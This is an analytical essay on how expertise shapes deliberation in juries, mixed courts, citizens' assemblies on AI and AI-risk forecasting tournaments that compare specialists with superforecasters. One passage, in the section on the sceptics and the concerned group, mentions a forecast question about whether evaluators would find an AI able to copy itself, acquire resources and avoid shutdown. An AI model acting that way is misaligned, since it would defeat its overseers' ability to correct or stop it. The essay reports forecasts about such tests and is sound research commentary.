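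The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Among jurors who heard technical testimony, 11 of 12 sided with the worker when his expert had impressive credentials, and 10 of 16 did so when the credentials were modest. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.18, so chance could easily account for it. The probability estimates are more convincing, though they too come from small groups. The jurors also saw no cross-examination and never discussed the case. Discussion might have exposed how little some of them had understood, or spread the effect of the credentials to jurors who had followed the argument.

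Studies of actual trials find a larger role for the content of expert testimony. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered both the witness and the testimony. People may overstate how carefully they reasoned, but the questions that jurors asked during the Arizona trials also suggest that they attended to content. *Juror Questions During Trial*, by Diamond, Rose and colleagues, analysed these questions, which Arizona allows jurors to submit in writing. Jurors put 257 questions to experts across the fifty trials. Only 5.8%, about 15, concerned credentials or experience, and a third concerned causes.

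These results are compatible with the experiment. Jurors who ask about causes have understood enough to form a question, while confused jurors may ask nothing and trust the professor. On a technical panel, an engineer who explains a test in plain language gives the others something to assess besides the engineer's reputation.

A second expert doesn't always help lay people judge the first. Hans describes an experiment in which Levett and Kovera varied the quality of one expert's evidence and whether an opposing expert replied. The reply made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert even when that expert's evidence was good, and it didn't help them detect poor evidence. A panel that hears two engineers contradict each other could likewise discount both.

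Hearing only one side can also mislead a jury. Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, reviewed thirteen complex trials and judged eleven of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In an asbestos trial that went wrong, an expert told the jury that the plaintiffs' lung disease gets worse over time. The jurors understood this testimony, but the defence called no witness to explain that the disease's course varies, so they awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest.

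### Jurors who are specialists

Some jurors know the technical field. About 22% of the jurors in the filmed Arizona trials had work experience related to the evidence, according to a press article reproduced in the blog post *Why Criminal Defense Attorneys Hate Josh, Part III* (2005). The number of such jurors has probably grown as American courts have stopped automatically excusing doctors, lawyers and other professionals.

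In mock juries that Diamond and Casper studied in 1992, people with relevant knowledge were more likely to become leaders. That may improve a verdict, but it creates a fairness problem because neither side's lawyers can hear or correct what these jurors tell the others. A nurse on a malpractice jury, for example, can describe normal practice without testifying in public and facing cross-examination, as an expert witness would.

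Courts have not settled how jurors should treat their own professional expertise. New York's courts told professionals to keep it out of the jury room, and Post (2006) reported in *Experts on Juries* that no other court system then singled out professionals in its instructions. Diamond doubted that jurors could obey, since most would find it impossible to separate professional knowledge from everything else they know. Courts elsewhere commonly tell jurors to decide on the evidence presented in court and also to use their common sense and experience, which leaves a nurse to work out which instruction applies to medical knowledge. Lawyers sometimes avoid the problem by using their challenges to keep people with relevant knowledge off the jury.

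Other legal systems bring in specialists. Norwegian judges can appoint expert lay judges in complex economic crime cases. Some countries use assessors, people such as scientists or businesspeople who usually sit through the whole case and advise the judge. Their opinions generally don't bind the judge, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. A technical panel could similarly have engineers inform the discussion without giving their own estimates. This would limit the engineers' formal weight, but they could still sway everyone else's estimates.

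### When lay people sit with professional judges

Eighteen EU countries have mixed courts for criminal cases and sixteen for civil cases, according to *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*. These courts resemble a mixed-expertise panel more closely than a jury does, because professional and lay judges deliberate together and their votes usually count equally. In *Judgment by Peers*, Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024) review research from several countries and conclude that professional judges dominate deliberation and that lay judges rarely disagree with them.

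Lay judges often have enough votes to win. The table draws on that review and, for China, on *Double Whammy*, a study of the country's lay assessors.

| Court | Formal power of lay members | Evidence of their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Equal votes | They rarely changed verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences, in a classic 1972 study |
| Córdoba, Argentina | Eight lay members and three professionals, one of whom votes only to break a tie | More than three-quarters of verdicts were unanimous; lay members were more lenient when the court split |
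| Japan | Six lay members and three professionals; a majority must include a professional | The conviction rate was nearly 100% before the reform and has stayed at 98% or above |
| Norway | Lay members can outvote the professionals | No figures exist on how often they do |
| China | Equal powers in law | Sceptics call them "the ears of the deaf"; they have reportedly outvoted judges on occasion |

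Croatian lay judges seldom asked questions at trial, and professional judges and lawyers thought their questions unimportant. Professional judges also described lay judges' comments during deliberation as infrequent and minor. Lay judges rarely disagreed with the professionals or outvoted them. This evidence comes largely from the professionals' opinions, and a judge who expects little from lay colleagues may not notice when they make a good point. Still, it matches what status characteristics theory predicts, and Ivković uses that theory in *Ears of the Deaf* to explain how mixed courts work.

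High agreement alone is poor evidence that professional judges dominate. Kalven and Zeisel's American juries reached the judge's preferred verdict 78% of the time even though no judge sat with them in the jury room. In most cases the evidence clearly favors one side, so Córdoba's unanimous verdicts could include many in which the lay members would have reached the same verdict on their own. But the American juries still disagreed with the judge in about one case in five, so if lay judges elsewhere "rarely" disagree, a professional's presence may be suppressing some disagreement. The countries, cases and methods differ too much to say how much.

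German practice shows some ways this could happen. The professional judge presides over both the hearing and the deliberation, as Machura explains in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (2016). *Relations between Lay and Professional Judges in Germany* (2007) summarizes an earlier article by Machura on how judges keep control. One example it gives is that professional judges must by law let lay judges question witnesses, but they offer the opportunity in a way that does little to encourage questions.

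The small number of votes in a mixed court also helps the professional judge. In a common type of German criminal court, two lay assessors sit with one professional judge, who needs to persuade only one of them to avoid being outvoted. Anecdotal evidence suggests that lay assessors who don't agree with each other from the start have almost no chance of prevailing. A judge who loses the vote still has ways to help an appeal succeed.

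A presiding judge therefore has legal knowledge, control of the discussion and some power over what happens afterwards. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of these advantages. An engineer who is an ordinary member of a panel has only the advantage of expertise, so engineers may dominate panels less than judges dominate mixed courts. The comparison is closer when an engineer also chairs the panel.

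Mixed courts also tend to choose their lay members for being ordinary citizens, while panels choose economists and epidemiologists for what they know. Labour courts are more like panels. An Austrian labour court has one legally trained judge, one lay judge representing employers and one representing employees, and the lay judges know workplaces better than most lawyers do. Researchers conducted 177 interviews about labour courts in Great Britain, Germany and France, and found that professional judges dominated less consistently than they usually do in mixed courts. This fits the theory, since workplace experience is a marker that bears directly on the case.

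### Voting rules and the first vote

A voting rule can protect a member whom the others would prefer to ignore. If ten votes out of twelve are enough for a verdict, the ten can stop listening to the other two, but under a unanimity rule they have to persuade both. *Representation through Participation* cites research finding that juries deliberate longer when they must be unanimous. All 302 juries in the paper's own data worked under a unanimity rule, so the data can't show whether the rule made quieter jurors speak more. Longer deliberation also doesn't prove that the verdicts are better, and a holdout who gives in may be tired rather than convinced.

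Unanimity can also produce deadlock. Early jury laws in Argentina's provinces allowed majority verdicts because legislators feared that many juries would fail to agree. Those juries worked well enough that later provinces required unanimity. Japan uses a compromise in which three judges and six lay members decide a case by five votes, including at least one from a judge. The judges therefore need at least two lay members to reach a majority. A technical panel could adopt a similar rule by requiring support from at least one engineer and at least one other member for any joint conclusion.

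The order of discussion may matter as much as the number of votes. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington distinguished verdict-driven juries, which vote early and then argue for the positions they have taken, from evidence-driven juries, which go through the evidence first and vote later. Evidence-driven juries tend to discuss more of the case. Verdict-driven juries put more pressure on members to join the majority, yet they are more likely to deadlock, perhaps because people find it harder to abandon an opinion they have announced.

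Most of this evidence is correlational. Strong views that jurors already hold could cause both the early vote and the deadlock. In *Representation through Participation*, the timing of the first vote had no detectable relationship with how much jurors said they took part. The case for starting with the evidence therefore rests more on what juries discuss than on who speaks. For a panel, the riskiest opening would be to ask each member in turn to state a probability aloud. Private written estimates would be less risky because nobody has a public position to defend.

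### Where the comparison with technical panels fails

A jury usually decides what happened, using evidence that all the jurors have heard. Members of a technical panel judge what will happen, and they often hold different pieces of evidence. A dominant member could therefore do more harm on a technical panel than on a jury. If an engineer silences an epidemiologist, the panel may lose a fact that nobody else knows, whereas a jury loses an interpretation of shared testimony when a dominant juror silences a quieter one.

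Jurors also rarely learn whether their verdict was right, so the reputation of a confident juror who leads the others to a false verdict may not suffer. Panels that answer questions about the near future can score their members against what happens and check whether the most influential members are accurate enough to justify their influence.

Verdicts also omit most of what a panel needs to know about its members' estimates. Suppose a civil jury must decide whether a chemical more likely than not caused an illness. One juror thinks the probability is 55% and another thinks it is 95%, but they cast the same vote. If a forceful colleague then talks the second juror down to 60%, the verdict doesn't change, and a researcher counting votes will see no influence. If the panel reported probabilities, the researcher would see that juror's estimate fall by 35 percentage points.

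## How citizens' assemblies use expert witnesses

Citizens' assemblies on public policy use experts much as some judges use assessors, who give their opinion but don't decide the case. Lay members write the recommendations, and experts appear only as witnesses. The experts have no vote, but they still influence what the members believe.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear and question witnesses during a learning phase, then discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and finally agree on recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, often with 15 to 20 members. Governments and researchers have used these formats widely. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) cites an OECD database that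 lists 733 cases up to 2023.

A Deliberative Poll is a related format in which participants make no joint recommendation. Randomly selected participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question panels of experts, and then fill in the same questionnaire again.

Research on these formats suggests that the information members receive changes their opinions more than any other part of the process, so it matters a great deal who supplies it.

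### Where experts can steer an assembly

Experts can affect the outcome through the choice of witnesses, the framing of the question, and the answers members get while they deliberate.

Choosing witnesses is difficult. In 2013 and 2014, three citizens' juries in Scotland, with 47 members in total, considered onshore wind farms. A stewarding board drew up the list of possible witnesses, and the organisers approached 25 people to find seven. One of the seven was a board member who stepped in because nobody else would. All seven were men. They received expenses but no fee, which favours people whose job or cause gives them a reason to attend. Each jury heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against, and one who was supposed to be neutral, though jurors and other witnesses doubted that he was.

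Members could choose the witnesses themselves, as jurors in one project on nuclear energy did when they picked their later witnesses from a list. But people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may pick witnesses who agree with them. Outsiders often can't check how witnesses were chosen, whoever chose them. Roberts et al. (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers identify and select experts or the people who oversee expert input.

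The framing of the question can settle part of the answer before any witness speaks. Pop Stefanija and Heyman helped to run a citizens' jury in Brussels on how an AI system should ration electricity during shortages. The researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the jury was part of a research project about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

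The third opening comes during the discussion. The Scottish witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, took questions for about 20, and later answered the remaining questions in writing. No witness attended the second day, when the jurors deliberated. Instead, two of the organisers acted as information officers. They used a handbook and the earlier testimony to answer questions, and sometimes challenged a consensus that jurors had reached too easily. This helped the jurors with complicated points, but it also means that an information officer summarises the evidence just as members are making up their minds, with no opposing witness there to object.

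### Do better-off members pull the group their way?

Members also influence each other, and the jury research suggests that educated and affluent members will have more than their share of influence. The largest test of this in an assembly-like setting pooled twenty-one Deliberative Polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls included 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for each issue it discussed gave 2,601 cases.

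The researchers put every policy attitude on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three quantities for each case:

- Homogenisation = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's attitudes before and after discussion. It is positive if members became more alike.
- Polarisation = the change in the group's average, counted as positive if it moved towards the nearer end of the scale.
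- Domination = the same change, counted as positive if the average moved towards the starting position of the group's advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

For example, suppose a group's average starts at 0.60 and its better-educated members start at 0.70. If the group's average ends at 0.63, domination is +0.03. If it ends at 0.57, domination is −0.03, and the group has moved away from where its better-educated members started.

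| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (by sex, education, income, or all three) | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These effects are very small. In a group of twenty with a typical spread of views, two people each moving 0.1 towards the average would produce slightly more homogenisation than the polls did. The effects were small even though people changed their minds, with the average participant's attitude moving by about 0.20. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other by roughly similar amounts.

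So unequal influence is not inevitable when people of different standing talk. But Deliberative Polls have protections that many panels lack. They do not ask for a joint decision, and their organisers firmly discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. Members of an assembly that must agree on a text face more pressure to converge.

"Domination" in these polls also differs somewhat from the dominance that worries organisers of technical panels, because a person's influence on policy attitudes can't be judged by accuracy. The measure would also mostly miss the influence of witnesses. If a persuasive expert moved educated and less educated members equally, the domination score would average out near zero. Strong agreement with a single expert would normally narrow the spread of views, and the spread hardly narrowed. But the polls' balanced briefings already make such one-sided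 influence unlikely, and a jury with two witnesses has less protection against it.

Group averages can also hide how arguments changed members' opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to members selectively accepting well-reasoned arguments, which can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss.

### Politicians and citizens at the same tables

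The Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 is closer to a mixed-expertise panel, because politicians sat as full members. It had a chair, 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians. The government set eight of its topics, including same-sex marriage, the voting age and the electoral system, and the members chose two more. Members talked at tables of seven or eight, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and voted by secret ballot so that parties could not control how their politicians voted.

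Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, looked for signs that the politicians had dominated the discussion. Note-takers had counted 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians. The politicians, who were a third of the members, made 39% of the contributions, or about a quarter more per head than the citizens. Farrell and colleagues call the difference slight. It was probably larger in the public sessions, where politicians tended to reach the microphone first.

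In surveys at the end of the weekends, citizens agreed in 14% of responses that some participants had dominated, and disagreed in 71%. One citizen said of the politicians, "They'd say what they had to say, and then they'd shut up."

Reports of domination varied with the topic, however, coming from 15% to 20% of all respondents on the three weekends about the electoral system and parliamentary reform, and 6% to 12% on the others. Citizens in interviews also remembered politicians being more prominent on technical matters, and occasionally guiding the note-taker's summary. On electoral and parliamentary reform, politicians had both inside knowledge and careers at stake, as engineers who discuss AI often do, so the surveys can't show which made them more forceful.

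Farrell and colleagues conclude that the politicians did affect the outcome on electoral reform, which most Irish politicians oppose. The evidence for that effect is weak. Of 31 members who answered both before and after that debate, 20 favoured change beforehand and about 17 afterwards, which is still a majority. A regression on the weekend surveys showed nothing significant. In a survey after the Convention ended, politicians were less keen on electoral reform than their general support for change would predict, but this result was also not significant (p = 0.064), and it shows a difference of opinion rather than influence.

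A British experiment in 2015 went less well. Its organisers ran one assembly of citizens alone and another of citizens and politicians. Citizens in the mixed assembly were more likely to say that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. The mixed assembly met for only two weekends, while the Irish members had over a year to get used to each other. Most technical panels have a timetable closer to the British one.

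### What witnesses and jurors made of each other

Interviewers later spoke to all seven witnesses from the Scottish wind farm juries. At least three had thought their job was to educate the jurors, although the organisers had asked most of them to present evidence and arguments from their own standpoint. Four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time available. Each witness considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' poor, and several worried that jurors would be won over by charm.

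The researchers who watched the juries found that jurors mostly used their questions to get facts and clear up confusion, and that in their deliberations they tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. But some witnesses made unsupported claims, and none sent their slides in advance, although the organisers had asked them to. Jurors also had no session on how to assess evidence before the testimony began, and the researchers later recommended adding one.

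These observations show that jurors examined what they heard, but not whether they ended up trusting the right witness. Opposing witnesses probably helped, as some evidence from Deliberative Polls suggests that participants feel freer to judge an issue for themselves once they see experts disagree. In the Scottish juries, however, all the witnesses disliked the for-and-against format, and most thought it too simple for an issue with more than two sides. A debate can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a standard one, which is a particular danger when the question is factual.

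### Citizens' panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in London in November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) announced 12 members, and 11 took part. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the selection reflected the country's diversity in age, ethnicity, region and familiarity with AI, among other characteristics. Over four days, the members attended public talks, tried out generative AI tools, questioned experts and wrote seven recommendations.

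Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a session with experts from a government department, a philanthropic organisation, an academic programme on responsible AI and an institute that studies work. They were not mainly engineers, so they were much better suited to a discussion about who should govern AI than to one about what the next models would be able to do.

The panel's conclusions appear in *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a collection from the series of events that the members attended. The members took some large claims about the technology more or less as given. For jobs, they recommended training and a safe transition to working alongside AI, which presupposes that AI will change work a good deal. An exercise about life in 2028 "if AI is going well" asked them what they wanted, without requiring them to judge how likely it was. They hoped for automated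 cars, help with cancer research and higher crop yields.

Members argued much more about power. They asked why Britain had no stronger binding law on AI, and wanted penalties for companies that broke the rules. One said decisions should not be "left solely to the AI experts". Another asked whether the discussion should have started from what is good for society instead of the technology.

A facilitator reported that a number of members left with fewer fears and a more positive attitude to AI, having got past the hype. They may have learned that some fears were baseless, or adopted the outlook of people who work on AI after spending a week among them. The published account has no before-and-after measure of what members thought AI could do, so readers can't distinguish between these explanations. In the bulletin, the independent evaluator praises the team's energy and adaptability but does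 not mention expert influence.

The Brussels jury is more informative about expert influence, largely because Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own design. They selected 20 people from about 100 who volunteered through online and street campaigns. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. The jury heard two expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing groups could have testified, but the organisers left them out, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

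The jurors kept asking what data the rationing system would use and how it would reach decisions. Nobody could tell them, because the system did not exist. They had to accept that such a system was possible and then discuss who should get electricity first. They resisted in places. An exercise in which they chose between two invented households became emotional, and it led Pop Stefanija and Heyman to think that some of these dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to resolve. But the jury ultimately produced a list of seven principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, which closely resembled the lists that expert committees write.

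A larger assembly followed in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. The EPFL AI Center, a research centre at a technical university in Lausanne, began recruiting from 7,000 random addresses provided by the Federal Statistical Office. The 40 members made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The centre worked with researchers at the University of Geneva and an association called Demoscan, according to its *AI, good servant, bad master*. These partners provide some distance from the people who build AI. Even so, the centre is not a disinterested host, because it develops AI and also aims to educate the public about it.

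More assemblies may be coming. RTÉ reported in December 2025 that an Irish parliamentary committee had called for one on AI in its first interim report. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly.

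### Value questions and the facts behind them

Defenders of assemblies usually argue that they exist to answer questions about values. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say a jury is appropriate when the choice involves trade-offs and value judgments, has no clear right answer, and is not purely technical. On this view it doesn't matter much that members know less than the witnesses, because nobody is an expert on how much privacy to give up for a safer power supply. Some theorists propose a strict division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of a policy and experts work out the means and the likely consequences.

 

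Critics of the division point out that citizens care about means as well as aims, and that what people want from a technology also depends on what they think it can do. To use invented figures, suppose members read in a briefing that an AI system correctly identifies 99 of every 100 homes with life-supporting medical equipment. Members who want to protect sick people might well approve the system. If the true figure is 80, the system would miss 20 of every 100 such homes, and the same members might reject it without any change in their values. Their recommendation would have depended on the capability claim, even though it would look like a pure statement of values.

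This problem is greater for more ambitious assemblies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and the leading AI companies. How fast AI development should go depends partly on values, but also on what systems will be able to do in a few years. Many of the people with the most direct knowledge of unreleased systems work for those companies, so an assembly could exclude them as members and still depend on them as witnesses.

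Organisers can reduce the risk by separating claims about what the technology can do from the rest of the briefing, stating who believes each claim and how confidently, and asking members whether their recommendation would change if a claim turned out to be wrong. Opposing witnesses help only if they disagree about what the technology can do, because two witnesses who argue over regulation may share the same mistaken assumption about the technology itself.

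Assemblies usually produce recommendations and principles rather than estimates, and Deliberative Polls record attitudes. Unlike forecasts, none of these later turns out to be true or false. Researchers can therefore show that members changed their views after hearing a witness, but rarely whether those views became more accurate. Organisers could easily test this by privately asking members, before and after the testimony, for probabilities on a few capability questions that will resolve within a year.

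## Whether non-technical forecasters defer to AI specialists

Asking assembly members for probabilities before and after an engineer testifies would show whether they changed their minds. To find out whether they deferred, researchers would also have to give some members a prediction from an engineer and others the same prediction, in the same words, from a lawyer. Researchers have varied expert witnesses' credentials this way with mock jurors, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a panel judging what AI can do.

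The closest evidence is indirect and comes from forecasting projects that include both AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists. A superforecaster who moves towards a specialist's estimate may have deferred, or may have heard a good argument. Cases where a superforecaster keeps a very different estimate after months of discussion are easier to interpret, since that person clearly hasn't deferred.

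### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest of these projects to include a long debate. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

Rose Hadshar describes the procedure in a post written with the institute. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised both while working in teams. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations and rewarded accuracy. Some forecasts extended to 2100, too far ahead to reward accuracy directly, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts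 will say, and the closest predictions score best.

Specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of discussion. If the superforecasters had given the specialists' view as much weight as their own, their median for near-extinction would have been about 1.7%.

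One team recommended some deference, though not to its own specialists. Hadshar quotes the team's summary in a companion post on when advanced AI might arrive. The team noted that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and forecasters on the site Metaculus all expected it to arrive relatively early. The team wrote that, without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the question at length.

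The superforecasters' resistance may not carry over to ordinary lay members. Their record of accurate predictions gave them standing of their own in a forecasting contest. One participant also recalled teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames", so specialists' job titles were less likely to impress anyone. A lay member who meets a well-known engineer in person has no such record, and the engineer is not anonymous.

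### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues think the deadlock would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views. Participants may have done this more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. This evidence is mostly about the worried participants, so it explains less about why the superforecasters didn't change their views.

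Poor engagement is a simpler explanation for why few people changed their minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Others found their teammates' notes hasty or wished they could have talked by video. But the institute reports that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, so poor engagement can't be the full explanation.

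There were also few AI specialists to defer to. About 30 answered the main questions on AI risk, but only nine estimated when an advanced AI system would appear, and five estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by certain dates that artificial general intelligence had been achieved. On questions with so few specialists, many superforecasters may never have exchanged a message with one.

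Superforecasters also had some reason to doubt that the specialists represented their field. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists' higher estimates could reflect their knowledge of AI or the kind of people willing to spend months debating existential risks.

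The groups may have started with different assumptions about how fragile the world is. Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain that pattern, because knowing how to train a language model is little help in forecasting nuclear war. A general expectation that disasters happen, or that people usually avert them, explains it better.

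### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, so the groups differed in both outlook and expertise.

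Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

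This weakens the case that poor engagement caused the earlier deadlock. However, the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained little of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, were fairly similar, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

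Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggested in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the two groups may have imagined different systems when they agreed about powerful AI. Taken at face value, though, the figures mean the sceptics could have fully adopted the specialists' view of capability and still disagreed with them about risk. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

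Test results might persuade the sceptics where such arguments had failed. One of the most useful questions was whether the evaluation organisation METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened. Because they thought it so unlikely, the possibility added only about 0.009 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9) to their estimate. Learning the answer to even this question would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

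For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could mean that participants defer to others in their own group. The institute thinks it more likely that they would take a peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared, but it can't yet tell which explanation is right.

### Whether deference would have helped

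Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter questions have resolved. They include three tests of language models and one mathematics competition. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

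| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average probability** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |
| **Brier score** | **0.58** | **0.82** |

Since all four outcomes happened, each contributes (1 − p)² to the Brier score:

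Specialists: (0.786² + 0.750² + 0.565² + 0.914²) ÷ 4 = 0.58

Superforecasters: (0.907² + 0.928² + 0.799² + 0.977²) ÷ 4 = 0.82

Lower scores are better, so full deference to the specialists would have cut the superforecasters' score from 0.82 to 0.58, and moving halfway toward the specialists' forecasts would have cut it to 0.69. But the specialists also did badly, since anyone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. In all four cases, AI also advanced faster than expected, and scoring only such cases favors whoever predicts the most progress.

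The specialists' advantage disappeared in the full set of 38 resolved questions, which also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

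Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the specialists 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In these examples, as in the four on AI, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. Deferring to them would therefore have made superforecasters more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

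Expertise and forecasting skill did help. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

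Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so these scores can't settle the argument about catastrophe.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI specialists on this measure, the median chance of near-extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI specialists, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they are better at predicting what AI will do.

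### The two groups draw closer

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey people every month for three years. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its "experts" therefore include many people who don't build or evaluate AI systems.

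In the first three surveys, superforecasters' predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts on 26% and more on 4%. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71%.

The panel has since answered one question twice. Members placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the averages from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026:

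| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. By spring 2026, their full forecasts were nearly identical. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The public fell slightly further behind the experts.

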